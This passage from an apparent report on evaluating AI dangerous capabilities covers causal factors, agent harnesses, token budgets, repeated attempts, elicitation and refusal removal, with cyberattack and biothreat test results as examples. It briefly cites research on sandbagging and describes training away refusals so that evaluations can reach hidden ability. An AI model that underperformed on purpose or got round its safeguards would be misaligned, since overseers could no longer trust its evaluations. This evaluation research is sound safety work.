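Most benchmarks report an average score, and Voudouris and colleagues object to this with a thought experiment about a cup of tea. Someone with no theory of heat dips eight things into the tea, including tubes of unknown liquids, a piece of chocolate and a hand. Five react, so the person reports a temperature of 62.5%. Hotter tea will tend to get a higher score, but the score also depends on which objects were available, and it cannot distinguish between temperatures at which all eight react.

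A score of 62.5% on a set of maths problems also doesn't show whether the model failed problems because they were long or because they were unfamiliar, so it poorly predicts how the model would do on a different mix of problems.

Item response theory, a statistical method from psychological and educational testing, looks like a remedy. In its simplest form, each system has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty b:

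P(success) = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b))

A system whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. Researchers usually estimate all abilities and difficulties together from a table of which systems solved which tasks. Voudouris and colleagues argue that a high estimated difficulty then means only that many systems failed. The task might require long planning, or the systems might all have lacked a scanning program. The estimates can also shift when researchers add other systems to the table, although a system's capability can't depend on which others they test.

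*FUSE* uses item response theory to estimate how much hazardous knowledge twelve commercial models disclose. The criticism applies if its question difficulties come from those models' own answers. Such estimates can rank the twelve models, but a regulator can't use them to determine whether one model has crossed a threshold, because that requires a scale that doesn't depend on the other eleven.

Researchers can avoid the circularity by rating tasks independently of which systems take the test. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues did this by having GPT-4.1 rate each question against written rubrics. This only partly solves the problem, because someone still has to choose which demands the rubrics describe.

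The objection to averages is weaker for a narrow capability claim. The criminal-group claim concerns one specified network, so a plain average over repeated attempts under the right conditions is enough to test it. Evaluators need to know more of the function to draw conclusions about a harder network, a richer group or an attack too dangerous to test.

Voudouris and colleagues admit that no mature theory identifies which parts of the context matter. Researchers don't yet know, for example, which characteristics of cybersecurity tasks affect a model's performance. They compare this with early work on thermometers, which made progress despite false theories of heat because researchers stated their assumptions and revised them. For now, evaluators have to find the causes largely by experiment.

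### Finding causes by intervention

In *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026) developed an experiment of this kind for models that process images and video as well as text. They divide a task into steps and diagram which steps depend on which. For each prerequisite (a step that a later one relies on), they supply the correct answer in the prompt, supply a wrong answer, or supply nothing and let the model work it out. Comparing the success rates under these three conditions shows whether the model fails at the final step or at an earlier one.

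Twelve models attempted ten tasks with 46 steps in total. Without help, they did worst on cognitive steps, which require reasoning, with 41% correct, compared with 46% on steps about time and 56% on steps about space. When the models had the correct prerequisites, their cognitive score rose to 72%, above both time (61%) and space (67%). More than half of the cognitive errors had therefore come from mistakes in earlier steps. An evaluator who saw only the unaided scores might have mistaken reasoning for the models' main weakness.

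Two scores measure how much each prerequisite matters. The necessity score, N, is the share of success that disappears when the researchers supply every prerequisite except one. The sufficiency score, S, is the share of failure that disappears when they supply that prerequisite alone:

N = [P(all supplied) − P(all but this one supplied)] / P(all supplied)

S = [P(only this one supplied) − P(none supplied)] / [1 − P(none supplied)]

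Negative values count as zero. In one six-step task, supplying the answer to step 2 raised final accuracy from 27% to 65%, so step 2's sufficiency score was 0.38/0.73, or about 0.52. The models were worst at step 5, but the final result depended mostly on step 2. Across the benchmark, supplying the single most useful prerequisite gave 84% of the improvement from supplying all of them.

Evaluators could treat the stolen password in the earlier example as a prerequisite. The success rate is 60% with a supplied password and 30% without one, so the necessity score is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 and the sufficiency score is 0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.43. Supplying the password therefore removes about 43% of the failures.

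Causal factors don't always have the expected effect. Wrong prerequisites made 10 of the 12 models better at cognitive steps. Hu and colleagues suggest that even a wrong answer can give the model a structure for its reasoning. A prerequisite may also help on some questions and hurt on others, and a difference between success rates shows only the net effect. Hu and colleagues therefore treat both scores as lower bounds on how often the prerequisite makes the difference.

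The method requires a known answer for each step and a diagram that includes every important dependency. Researchers can provide both for a puzzle, but a network attack usually has several routes. An attacker without a password may find an unpatched server instead, and a diagram that leaves out this route would exaggerate how necessary the password is.

### Four classes of factor

The table groups factors by whether they are part of the capability claim and whether they change the probability of success. Its examples come from the fuller criminal-group claim, in which three people have two weeks and $5,000 for each attempt.

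| Class | Example | What evaluators should do |
|---|---|---|
| Defined and causal | The $5,000 limit | Match it to the actor |
| Defined only | The group's size, if one person could run the attack equally well | Fix it at the value in the claim |
| Causal only | The wording of the prompt | Vary it within the actor's reach |
| Neither | The name of the test network | Ignore it, but record it |

Matching matters most for a factor that is both defined and causal, because a wrong setting changes what the evaluation measures and probably the result too. Matching a factor that is only defined saves evaluators from having to prove that it has no effect.

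How evaluators should vary a factor that is only causal depends on the decision. If they want to rule out the capability, they should look for the best setting the group could find. If they want to predict how often such groups would succeed, they should average over the settings the groups would probably use.

Even factors that seem irrelevant are worth recording, because they may turn out to matter. *HEPTABench* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents in particle physics, takes a similar approach. It defines the tested configuration by six factors, including the model and its tools. Researchers also record other conditions, such as cost limits, but make them part of the experiment only if they deliberately vary them. A test of the criminal group would need to give cost limits more prominence, because the group's budget is part of the claim.

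Whether a factor changes the result can also depend on the model. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compared coding agents and found that the prompts built into agent software had less influence on stronger models. Evaluators should therefore retest a factor on each new model, whether or not it affected the previous one.

A factor can change class while the test stays the same, as the computing budget did when the criminal-group claim became more detailed. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) discusses a token limit that stops an agent before it has finished. If the benchmark is supposed to measure a general capacity for cyberattacks, the limit threatens internal validity, because the score may not reflect that capacity. If the benchmark explicitly measures one combination of model, agent software and budget, the score can be correct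 for that combination, but the limit threatens external validity, because the result may not hold in real use.

Under the general claim, the limit is only a causal factor, so evaluators should raise it until the success rate stops improving or the actor could no longer pay. The specific claim also defines the limit, so evaluators testing that claim should leave it unchanged. A limit isn't a causal factor under either claim if no run reaches it and the system has no information about it.

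### What each omission costs

In this invented example, two models try to take over the test network on a low or high budget, with or without hints from an expert.

| Setup | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Low budget, no hints | 10% | 5% |
| High budget, no hints | 40% | 20% |
| Low budget, expert hints | 35% | 35% |
| High budget, expert hints | 70% | 60% |

The criminal group can afford the high budget but has no expert, so the relevant success rates are 40% for Model A and 20% for Model B. With a threshold of 30%, only Model A has the capability.

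Suppose the evaluators overlook the budget and run every attempt with the low budget and no hints. Model A scores 10%, so they wrongly clear it, and the developer may release it without the precautions it needs. They also clear Model B, which happens to be correct, so rechecking Model B would not reveal the mistake.

Now suppose they keep the low budget but allow expert hints. Both models score 35% and exceed the threshold. This verdict is right for Model A only because the hints happened to add about as much as the missing money would have. If the threshold had been 38%, they would have cleared Model A, although the group would succeed with it 40% of the time. The verdict is wrong for Model B, which the developer might restrict unnecessarily. The two models also score the same, even though the group would succeed twice as often with Model A as with Model B.

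An evaluation can underestimate a model's danger if it leaves out a causal factor that the actor can exploit, such as the budget, and can overestimate it if it leaves out a defining factor, such as the lack of an expert. A cautious developer may prefer to overestimate the danger, but allowing hints on a low budget doesn't guarantee that result, because the test then provides more expertise than the actor would have but less money.

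As with the professional penetration testers, a generous test can rule out a capability only if it is at least as generous as the group's real situation on every factor. In this example, that means a high budget with hints, assuming hints never make a model worse. Models A and B score 70% and 60% on that test, which is too high to rule out the capability, so the evaluators would still have to run the test that matches the group's situation.

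They can't skip that test by subtracting the effect of the hints. On the low budget, hints add 30 points to Model B's score. Subtracting 30 points from its high-budget score of 60% gives 30%, exactly the threshold. Its actual high-budget score without hints is 20%, because hints add 40 points on that budget. The two factors interact, meaning the effect of one depends on the setting of the other.

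### Causes of success and causes of harm

The criminal group takes over a network to get money, and defenders can interfere before or after the takeover succeeds. A security team that notices the intruders and locks them out lowers the chance of a takeover, so it is a causal factor in the test. A company that restores its files from a backup and refuses to pay affects how much harm follows, but not whether the takeover succeeded.

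Evaluators should keep these apart. If they counted a takeover as a failure because the victim later recovered, the system's capability score would fall whenever companies bought better backups, although the system itself hadn't changed. The decision about precautions still needs both parts:

P(harm) = P(takeover) × P(harm | takeover)

If Model A succeeds in 40% of attempts and 80% of victims recover without serious loss, the probability of serious harm per attempt is 0.4 × 0.2, or 8%.

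This calculation fails if the recovery rate comes from attacks by weaker systems. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) gives a parallel case from legal work, in which lawyers catch 90% of the defects in drafts by several AI systems. The weaker systems mostly invent citations, which any reviewer notices, while the stronger ones mostly leave out an important case, which is much easier to miss. The 90% average therefore overstates how well review works for the strongest systems. Similarly, a more capable system might delete the backups before it encrypts the files. If only 30% of Model A's victims could recover, the probability of serious harm would be 0.4 × 0.7, or 28%.

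For chemical and biological misuse, *FUSE* similarly reports how often a model withholds harmful content separately from how usable the content is when the model complies. Models that resisted manipulation well did not produce less usable content once they complied, so a single combined score would have hidden a difference that matters to a persistent attacker.

### Too many combinations to test

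One objection is that nobody can test so many factors. Ten factors with two settings each have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, and each combination needs repeated runs. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026), an experiment on coding agents, used 544 runs per condition to have at least an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168. At that price, 544 runs would cost about $91,000, and 544 runs for each of the 1,024 combinations would cost about $94 million.

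The four classes make the problem much smaller. Of the ten factors in the Zero Energy table, the fuller criminal-group claim fixes six: the system version, human help, the computing budget, network access, safeguards and the scoring rule. A seventh, the number of attempts, affects the precision of the result, not the chance that any one attempt succeeds. That leaves only prompts, tools and agent software to vary. With two settings each, testing all eight combinations would cost about $730,000.

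Hu and colleagues also had too many combinations to test. When they tested one prerequisite of a task, each of the others could be correct, wrong, or left to the model, so a task with n prerequisites had 3ⁿ⁻¹ possible backgrounds for each test. They used only the three in which all the other prerequisites were treated the same way.

Some evidence supports testing factors one at a time. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components of agent software, such as planning, memory and tool use. For a small Llama model on a question-answering benchmark, a formula that added the components' separate effects explained about 92% of the variation in scores.

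However, some effects reversed between models. Adding a self-review step to tool use lowered the small model's score by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, and raised a larger model's score by the same amount. The agent with all five components never clearly beat the best smaller combination, so evaluators can't assume that a system performs best with everything switched on. Liu used mostly small models and harmless tasks, and the components made almost no difference to the most capable model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

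Interactions between factors can also be large. *Causal Discovery Bench* (2026) tests whether an agent can find causes by running experiments. Without analysis tools, increasing the budget 125-fold raised the agent's success rate from 17% to 78%. With four statistical tools, the agent did even better on the original budget. Evaluators who varied only the budget would have greatly overestimated the budget needed for success.

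To rule out a capability, evaluators don't need to measure the effect of every factor. They only need the highest success rate within the actor's reach, so they can try many setups briefly and then test the most promising one thoroughly. They should use new runs for the final test. If eight setups all have a true success rate of 20% and each gets ten runs, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will succeed four or more times and appear to have a rate of 40% or higher. Reynolds describes the same bias in choosing the most extreme results and estimating their size from the same trials.

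This kind of search can still miss a combination that works only when all its factors are present. Evaluators can allow for this with a safety margin below the threshold, as they do for other gaps in elicitation.

### From the test to deployment

A second objection is that test results may not carry over to real use. Reynolds uses the philosopher Nelson Goodman's term "projectibility" for whether a result justifies a conclusion about particular unobserved cases. That depends on the conclusion, so a test can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another.

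Reynolds compares the tested case with the target case in five respects. Each mismatch requires its own evidence that the result still holds despite the difference. The table compares AISI's Zero Energy test with an attack by the criminal group in these five respects.

| Respect | Zero Energy | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The model with its tools, safeguards off | The public product, safeguards on |
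| Population | One network built for the test | The networks of companies that the group might extort |
| Conditions | No security team, no internet, more internal access than intended | Possibly a security team, internet access, a start from outside |
| Outcome | Recovery of the administrator's password hash | Payment of a ransom |
| Period | The model and agent software at the time of the test | Later versions, better agent software, newly patched systems |

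Even if all five match, the result may not carry over, because another factor may change the effect, as the type of defect did in Reynolds' legal example. Several studies may also share the same model or test items, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent studies would.

Reynolds often prefers to avoid the comparison by collecting evidence in the target setting. In an invented example, a law firm tests an AI research assistant on its own files and accepts defects in at most 3% of the final memos. For one type of request, 1 of 200 memos is defective. The upper confidence bound is 2.35%, so the evidence supports using the assistant. When irrelevant cases are added to the search results, 2 of 200 are defective and the upper bound is 3.11%, which leaves the question unresolved. For another type of request, 18 of 200 are defective and the lower bound is 5.9%, so the evidence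 refutes the claim that the assistant meets the 3% limit.

Evaluators can rarely test a dangerous capability directly, so they depend on proxy tasks. They can make the test more like the target, for example by testing the public product or by adding a security team to the test network, but they have to extrapolate across the differences that remain. Voudouris and colleagues compare this to how engineers estimate a material's strength without loading it until it fails catastrophically, but concede that the main difficulty is finding features that harmless and dangerous tasks share.

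Causal tests help evaluators decide which mismatches matter. If doubling the number of machines on the test network hardly changes the success rate, a moderate difference in size is probably not a serious problem. If adding a security team halves the rate, a result from an undefended network is weak evidence about a defended one. It is therefore still unclear whether GPT-6.2 Astra could take over the Zero Energy network against an active defence.

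## Experiments on tools, agent software and computing budget

The fuller criminal-group claim does not fix the prompts, tools or agent software, and a more general claim does not fix the computing budget either. Researchers test how much these factors matter by changing them while keeping the model the same. The resulting differences range from almost nothing to 80 percentage points.

### One model with two kinds of memory

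ARC-AGI-3 is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions. Players must work out the rules and the goal by acting, and their score depends on how many actions they need compared with human testers. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports two headline scores for the same model, 62.7% with one set of agent software and 99.9% with another.

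The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next, and it replaces older material with a summary when a conversation gets long (compaction). The adapter improves the model's memory without adding any information about the games.

The two headline scores come from different levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts. Comparing the same level in both columns gives a cleaner result:

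| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Reasoning effort made a large difference with the Standard harness but almost none with the adapter, where every score was close to the maximum. The adapter run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, less than the roughly $26,000 for the Standard run that scored 62.7%.

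OpenAI had already reported a similar effect for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026), the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% while it used about a sixth as many output tokens. ARC Prize's software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The software also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction. The 25-point gain is for both changes together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. OpenAI has an obvious interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra are consistent with its finding.

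Ignoring differences in tools, agent software or computing budget can badly distort a comparison between models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the GPT-5.6 Sol score came from the Standard harness. That comparison makes Astra, the newer model, look 92 points better. When both models use the Standard harness, the difference is 55 points.

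ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, while the adapter measures what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. The adapter score is the relevant one for the criminal-group claim, since the group would use the product with those features.

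### Agent software in cyber and autonomy tests

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparison much closer to the criminal group's situation. Ten professionals and several AI agents looked for security flaws in a university's live network of about 8,000 machines. Each participant's score depended on the severity of the flaws and the technical skill needed to find and exploit them.

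GPT-5 scored 53.2 with the researchers' own agent software (ARTEMIS), 38.6 with OpenAI's Codex and 19.4 with a simpler program called CyAgent. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model directs any number of sub-agents and writes a prompt for each, and another component checks their findings. GPT-5 found nothing with two other programs because it refused the task in one and got stuck early in the other.

These scores come from a single run per setup, and the number of confirmed flaws varied less than the scores. ARTEMIS found about six, and the other two found four each. Codex stopped in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours, while the researchers counted ten hours of work by ARTEMIS. Some of ARTEMIS's advantage may come from running the model for longer.

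ARTEMIS's advantage almost disappeared on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag puzzles. GPT-5 solved 48.6% of them with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. They explain that ARTEMIS adds no security knowledge but helps a model plan and organise long tasks, which matters less in a puzzle on one machine. Evaluators who compared agent software only on such puzzles could wrongly conclude that the choice of software hardly matters for a network attack.

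METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI systems work by themselves, found no clear benefit from commercial agent software. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in working time for a skilled person) that the model completes half the time. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 with both its own simple default software and Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-5 with both another METR program and Codex. When METR resampled the results many times, Claude Code came out ahead of METR's software in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex did so in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

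One reason may be that companies build these products for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help to a user who didn't exist. But such products can help on other tasks. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of a set of programming tasks with a standardised program and 55.4% with Claude Code. A result for one piece of agent software therefore applies only to the kind of task researchers tested and the alternative they compared it with.

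Agent software can also affect how many tokens a model uses to solve a task more than how often it succeeds. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that a given model's pass rate on coding tasks differed by at most 8 points between programs, but the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Under a tight token limit, a program that uses more tokens would fail tasks it could otherwise have finished.

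Some figures suggest that stronger models are less sensitive to the tools and software they are given, which would simplify evaluation. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, reports that GPT-4o's results on a coding benchmark ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the software, while those of Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. However, the second range combines results from two models.

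*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested whether the choice of agent software matters less for more capable models, and found evidence against this. Starace ran five models with three kinds of agent software on 139 general-assistant questions that required tasks such as searching the web and reading files. The plan was three attempts per question in each setup, and 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs finished. The largest difference between kinds of agent software was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, although Opus was the most capable of the three Anthropic models. GPT-5.5's results differed by only 4 to 6 points.

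The 28 points cannot be attributed to agent software alone, because the baseline program had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor instead. The figure also excludes runs affected by a software defect, and counting those runs as failures halves it to 14 points. Most comparisons also fail to isolate the effect of agent software, because replacing one program with another usually changes the prompts and tools too.

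Two tools with the same name may behave differently. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise by government AI institutes that tested for fraud and data leaks, using tools that only simulated their effects to avoid real damage. In some of the original tests, a language model had imitated the tools and could return different output each time. The researchers wrote fixed versions by hand so that every agent got consistent responses, which made the comparison fairer but somewhat less realistic.

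Using several programs may work better than looking for the best one. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) describes an experiment that ran several programs with the same model on the same security challenges, and concludes that combining them works best. If the criminal group can switch programs after a failure, evaluators should count a challenge as within its reach when any of the programs solves it.

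### Larger budgets in simulated attacks

Until late 2025, evaluators had some reason to stop agents early, because most models lost track of a long attack and gained little from extra tokens. Newer models make better use of extra tokens. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt on its private cyber tasks, and the security company Irregular allowed 1,000 turns on its own tasks. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

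AISI found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of points. If s₀ is the success rate at budget B₀, and c is the gain per doubling, then the rate at a larger budget B is approximately

s(B) = s₀ + c × log₂(B / B₀)

AISI describes a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. The larger budget is about 4.6 doublings of the smaller one, so c, the gain per doubling, is about 5.4 percentage points. At 10 million tokens the model would succeed about 17.5% of the time. Evaluators who stopped there would wrongly conclude that it falls well short of the 30% in the criminal-group claim.

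They would also have saved little money. A run with AISI's 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, a tiny part of the group's $5,000. The expense comes from testing many tasks many times, and AISI acknowledges it had too few runs to estimate the true success rates precisely. The formula must also stop holding at some point, since no success rate can exceed 100%.

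AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" tests whether a model can sustain a long attack on a simulated corporate network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* divides the attack into 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. AISI gave the newer models up to 100 million tokens per attempt and two older ones up to 10 million, and recorded how many steps each model had completed at each level of token use.

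Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16, also over ten attempts. Mythos Preview was still making progress near the 100-million-token limit, so AISI expected it to do better with a larger budget. The average number of steps would be a poor substitute for the success rate in the criminal-group claim, because an attacker who stops at step 22 hasn't taken over the network.

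The range was easier than many real targets because the models started with network access, there were no active defenders, and triggering a security alert had no consequences. With more tokens, a model can make more attempts at each step, but in a defended network some of those attempts would alert the victim. The gain from a larger budget could therefore be smaller against a company that monitors its systems.

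*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examined whether computing budgets matter as much outside cybersecurity. The researchers, mostly at AISI, ran six models on five benchmarks. Each model attempted each task five times with feedback on its answers and five times without. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget above the largest that published evaluations typically use.

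| Benchmark | Tasks in the experiment | Increase in tokens per run | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 advanced mathematics problems | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 expert questions | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | 86 command-line tasks | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 software tasks | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 |
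| HealthBench | 100 medical conversations | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 |

HealthBench scores hardly changed although the token budget rose more than 600-fold, so extra tokens were nearly useless in that setup. The TerminalBench budget rose by less than half a doubling, and all six models were still improving at the new limit, so the small gain there doesn't show that extra tokens are of little use.

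McFadyen and colleagues also reanalysed AISI's cyber data. On 71 capture-the-flag puzzles, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest of the five had stopped improving early in the attack, and a newer version of Mythos Preview had levelled off near the end. The threshold for "still improving" was low, requiring a gain of only one point per tenfold increase in budget.

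Newer models generally gained more from large budgets, mainly because they could solve harder tasks and solved them more consistently. A low limit can therefore hide more of a new model's ability than of an old one's. But when METR quadrupled the budget of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code to 32 million tokens, the model's time horizon barely changed. Evaluators can check whether a larger budget is likely to help by plotting success against tokens used and seeing whether the curve is still rising at their limit.

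### When an attacker really has ten attempts

Repeated attempts can turn a low success rate into a high one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 10% and n = 10, this is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A reader who overlooks the number of attempts could badly misjudge a model. For example, the programmer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.2% "within four attempts" on a test of reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its compiled code). If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a 70% success rate per attempt would produce that score.

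The formula also magnifies uncertainty. AISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on The Last Ones, and the model completed the range in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. A 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 0.3% to 45%, so its chance of succeeding at least once in ten new attempts could be anywhere from about 3% to nearly 100%.

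An attacker really has ten attempts only if a failure doesn't spoil the next one. Suppose each failed attack has a 50% chance of alerting the victim, who then shuts the attacker out for good. With a 10% success rate per attempt, the chance of succeeding within ten attempts falls from 65% to about 18%. A group that doesn't care which company it extorts can avoid this problem by moving to another target, as long as the companies don't warn each other.

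The attempts must also be independent. A 10% success rate across many networks could mean that the system has a 10% chance of success against each one, or that it always succeeds against a tenth of them and never against the rest. In the second case, attacking the same network ten times is no better than attacking it once. Evaluators need repeated runs on the same network to tell these cases apart.

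Attackers also have to recognise success. A criminal group can tell when it controls a network, but a novice with ten different laboratory protocols may not know which one works. In the experiment by McFadyen and colleagues, repeated answers raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam by 25 points when the software gave the model feedback on whether each answer was correct, and by 9 points when it didn't. Even the 9 points may overstate the gain for a user who can't judge the answers, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the results on most benchmarks.

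If the total computing budget is fixed, ten attempts must each be a tenth as long as a single attempt. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting the budget this way raised the average success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath only from 63% to 65%. Three of the newer models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one. A network attack probably resembles FrontierMath more than Humanity's Last Exam in this respect, since an agent needs many steps before it achieves anything.

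The fuller criminal-group claim allows two weeks and $5,000 per attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so the group could complete 21 such runs one after another in two weeks, for about $3,500. If failed runs did no damage and the runs were independent, a success rate of 1.7% per run would give the group a 30% chance of success per attempt. Evaluators who applied the 30% threshold to single runs would therefore require a success rate per run almost 18 times too high before counting the system as dangerous. They need to specify whether an "attempt" means one run or everything the group can do in two weeks.

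### Revealing an ability or supplying it

Better equipment can remove an obstacle that kept a model from using its ability, or it can do part of the work for the model. METR's elicitation guidelines of March 2024 offer a practical way to separate these cases by sorting failures according to how easily evaluators could fix them.

Some failures are "spurious", meaning that a small, general fix corrects them on almost any task. For example, the software might cut off the instructions, or the agent might submit an answer without checking it despite having plenty of tokens left. METR advised evaluators to fix such failures even during the final test, or to count the run as a success. A "real" failure has no obvious fix, as when a model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. Evaluators could try to correct real failures on practice tasks, but had to count any that remained in the final test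 against the model. METR called a third group "tradeoffs", because fixing them on one task might cause problems on others. For example, an agent that checks every step may avoid mistakes but run out of tokens.

By this standard, an evaluator may tell the model today's date or how its tools work, since that helps on many tasks, but telling it which server on the test network has an unpatched flaw supplies part of the solution. The memory settings in ARC-AGI-3 seem clearly to reveal an ability, because they contain nothing about any particular game and only let the model use what it has already worked out.

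ARTEMIS is harder to classify. It works on networks its designers hadn't seen, but people designed the way it divides and checks the work. *Cochise* (2026), a paper on agent software for penetration testing, cites evidence that such structure helps smaller models attack networks with several machines. It also says later models might do this planning themselves. The same program could then help a weak model plan but add little to a strong one.

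In another test by ARC Prize, Astra could write and run its own programs, and for a maze-like game it wrote tools to find routes and predict the movements of guards. Although Astra wrote these tools itself, ARC Prize attributes the results to the model and its tools together, partly because its human testers could not run code. The results are stronger evidence of what Astra can do when it can run code than of what it can do when it can't.

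This distinction matters if the system under test is the bare model. For the claim about the criminal group, evaluators only need to ask whether the group could get the equipment. The group could easily run code on a laptop but would be unlikely to get the tip about the unpatched server.

METR described its 2024 guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet used them for a full evaluation. Its more recent practice is simpler: it measures most models with two standard agent programs and occasionally checks these against commercial ones. METR still checks for spurious failures. In its 2026 comparison, it looked for tasks on which the commercial software did unusually badly, and restored credit for correct answers that the scoring program had rejected because of extra spaces or line breaks. AISI has developed its own checklist for elicitation experiments.

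### Equipment that doesn't exist yet

Experiments can only compare tools and agent software that someone has already built, so even the best score is a lower bound on what the model might do later. Testers may also miss improvements that already exist. For example, the settings that tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 were already part of OpenAI's own products.

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. AISI suggests that elicitation experiments could also help forecast the abilities of future models. It is harder to forecast what an existing model could do with future tools and agent software. Evaluators can extrapolate a curve of success against tokens beyond the budget they tested, but the curve applies only to the agent software they used. New software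 might use tokens far more efficiently or get past a step at which every earlier run failed.

Evaluators can at least record how far off their projections were. METR's 2024 guidelines recommended having a second team try to beat the original score, and later comparing the model's actual performance with the projection. If newer tools and agent software had typically added 15 percentage points to earlier models' scores, a developer with a 30% threshold would have a reason to act when a model scores 15%.

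Kimi K3's single success on The Last Ones may soon understate what people can do with it, because Moonshot AI released the weights and anyone can now try it with better tools, better agent software or a larger computing budget.

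## Experiments on refusals, hidden ability and test awareness

Better tools and a larger budget don't help if a system refuses the task. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored zero on a set of questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. Human experts score about 20% on these questions. After the researchers trained the model to comply and to get better at biology, it scored higher than the experts.

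This is why evaluators test versions of a model without refusal training, called helpful-only models. Developers may have to make such a version specially, because a model often learns to refuse in the same training that teaches it other skills.

Evaluators need to check that the special version complies. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) points out that Meta described some of its cybersecurity tests as "without guardrails" although the models kept refusing. Removing refusals can also damage a model. Wallace and colleagues brought refusals close to 0% without lowering gpt-oss's scores on graduate-level science questions, but in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), similar training made models worse at most tasks. Testing a damaged version would lead evaluators to underestimate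 the original. They can look for damage by comparing the two versions on harmless tasks that neither refuses.

Refusals don't explain every low score. In OpenAI's cybersecurity tests gpt-oss never refused, so a version without refusals had nothing to gain there.

### Why a release decision needs both results

A claim about the released product needs a second test with the safeguards on. Suppose the bare model takes over the test network in 40% of runs, and the product complies with the request in 10% of runs. If the product is as capable as the bare model whenever it complies, it succeeds in 0.1 × 0.4, or 4%, of runs. The 4% rate applies when people use the product as it is, but the 40% rate is the relevant one if someone steals the weights or gets round the safeguards.

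Even a 4% success rate per run may be too high. If the criminal group can make ten independent runs, it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34%, which is above the 30% threshold. If the developer permanently closes the group's account after the first refusal, the probability stays close to 4%. A test of the product should therefore include account monitoring and last long enough for the monitoring to affect the result.

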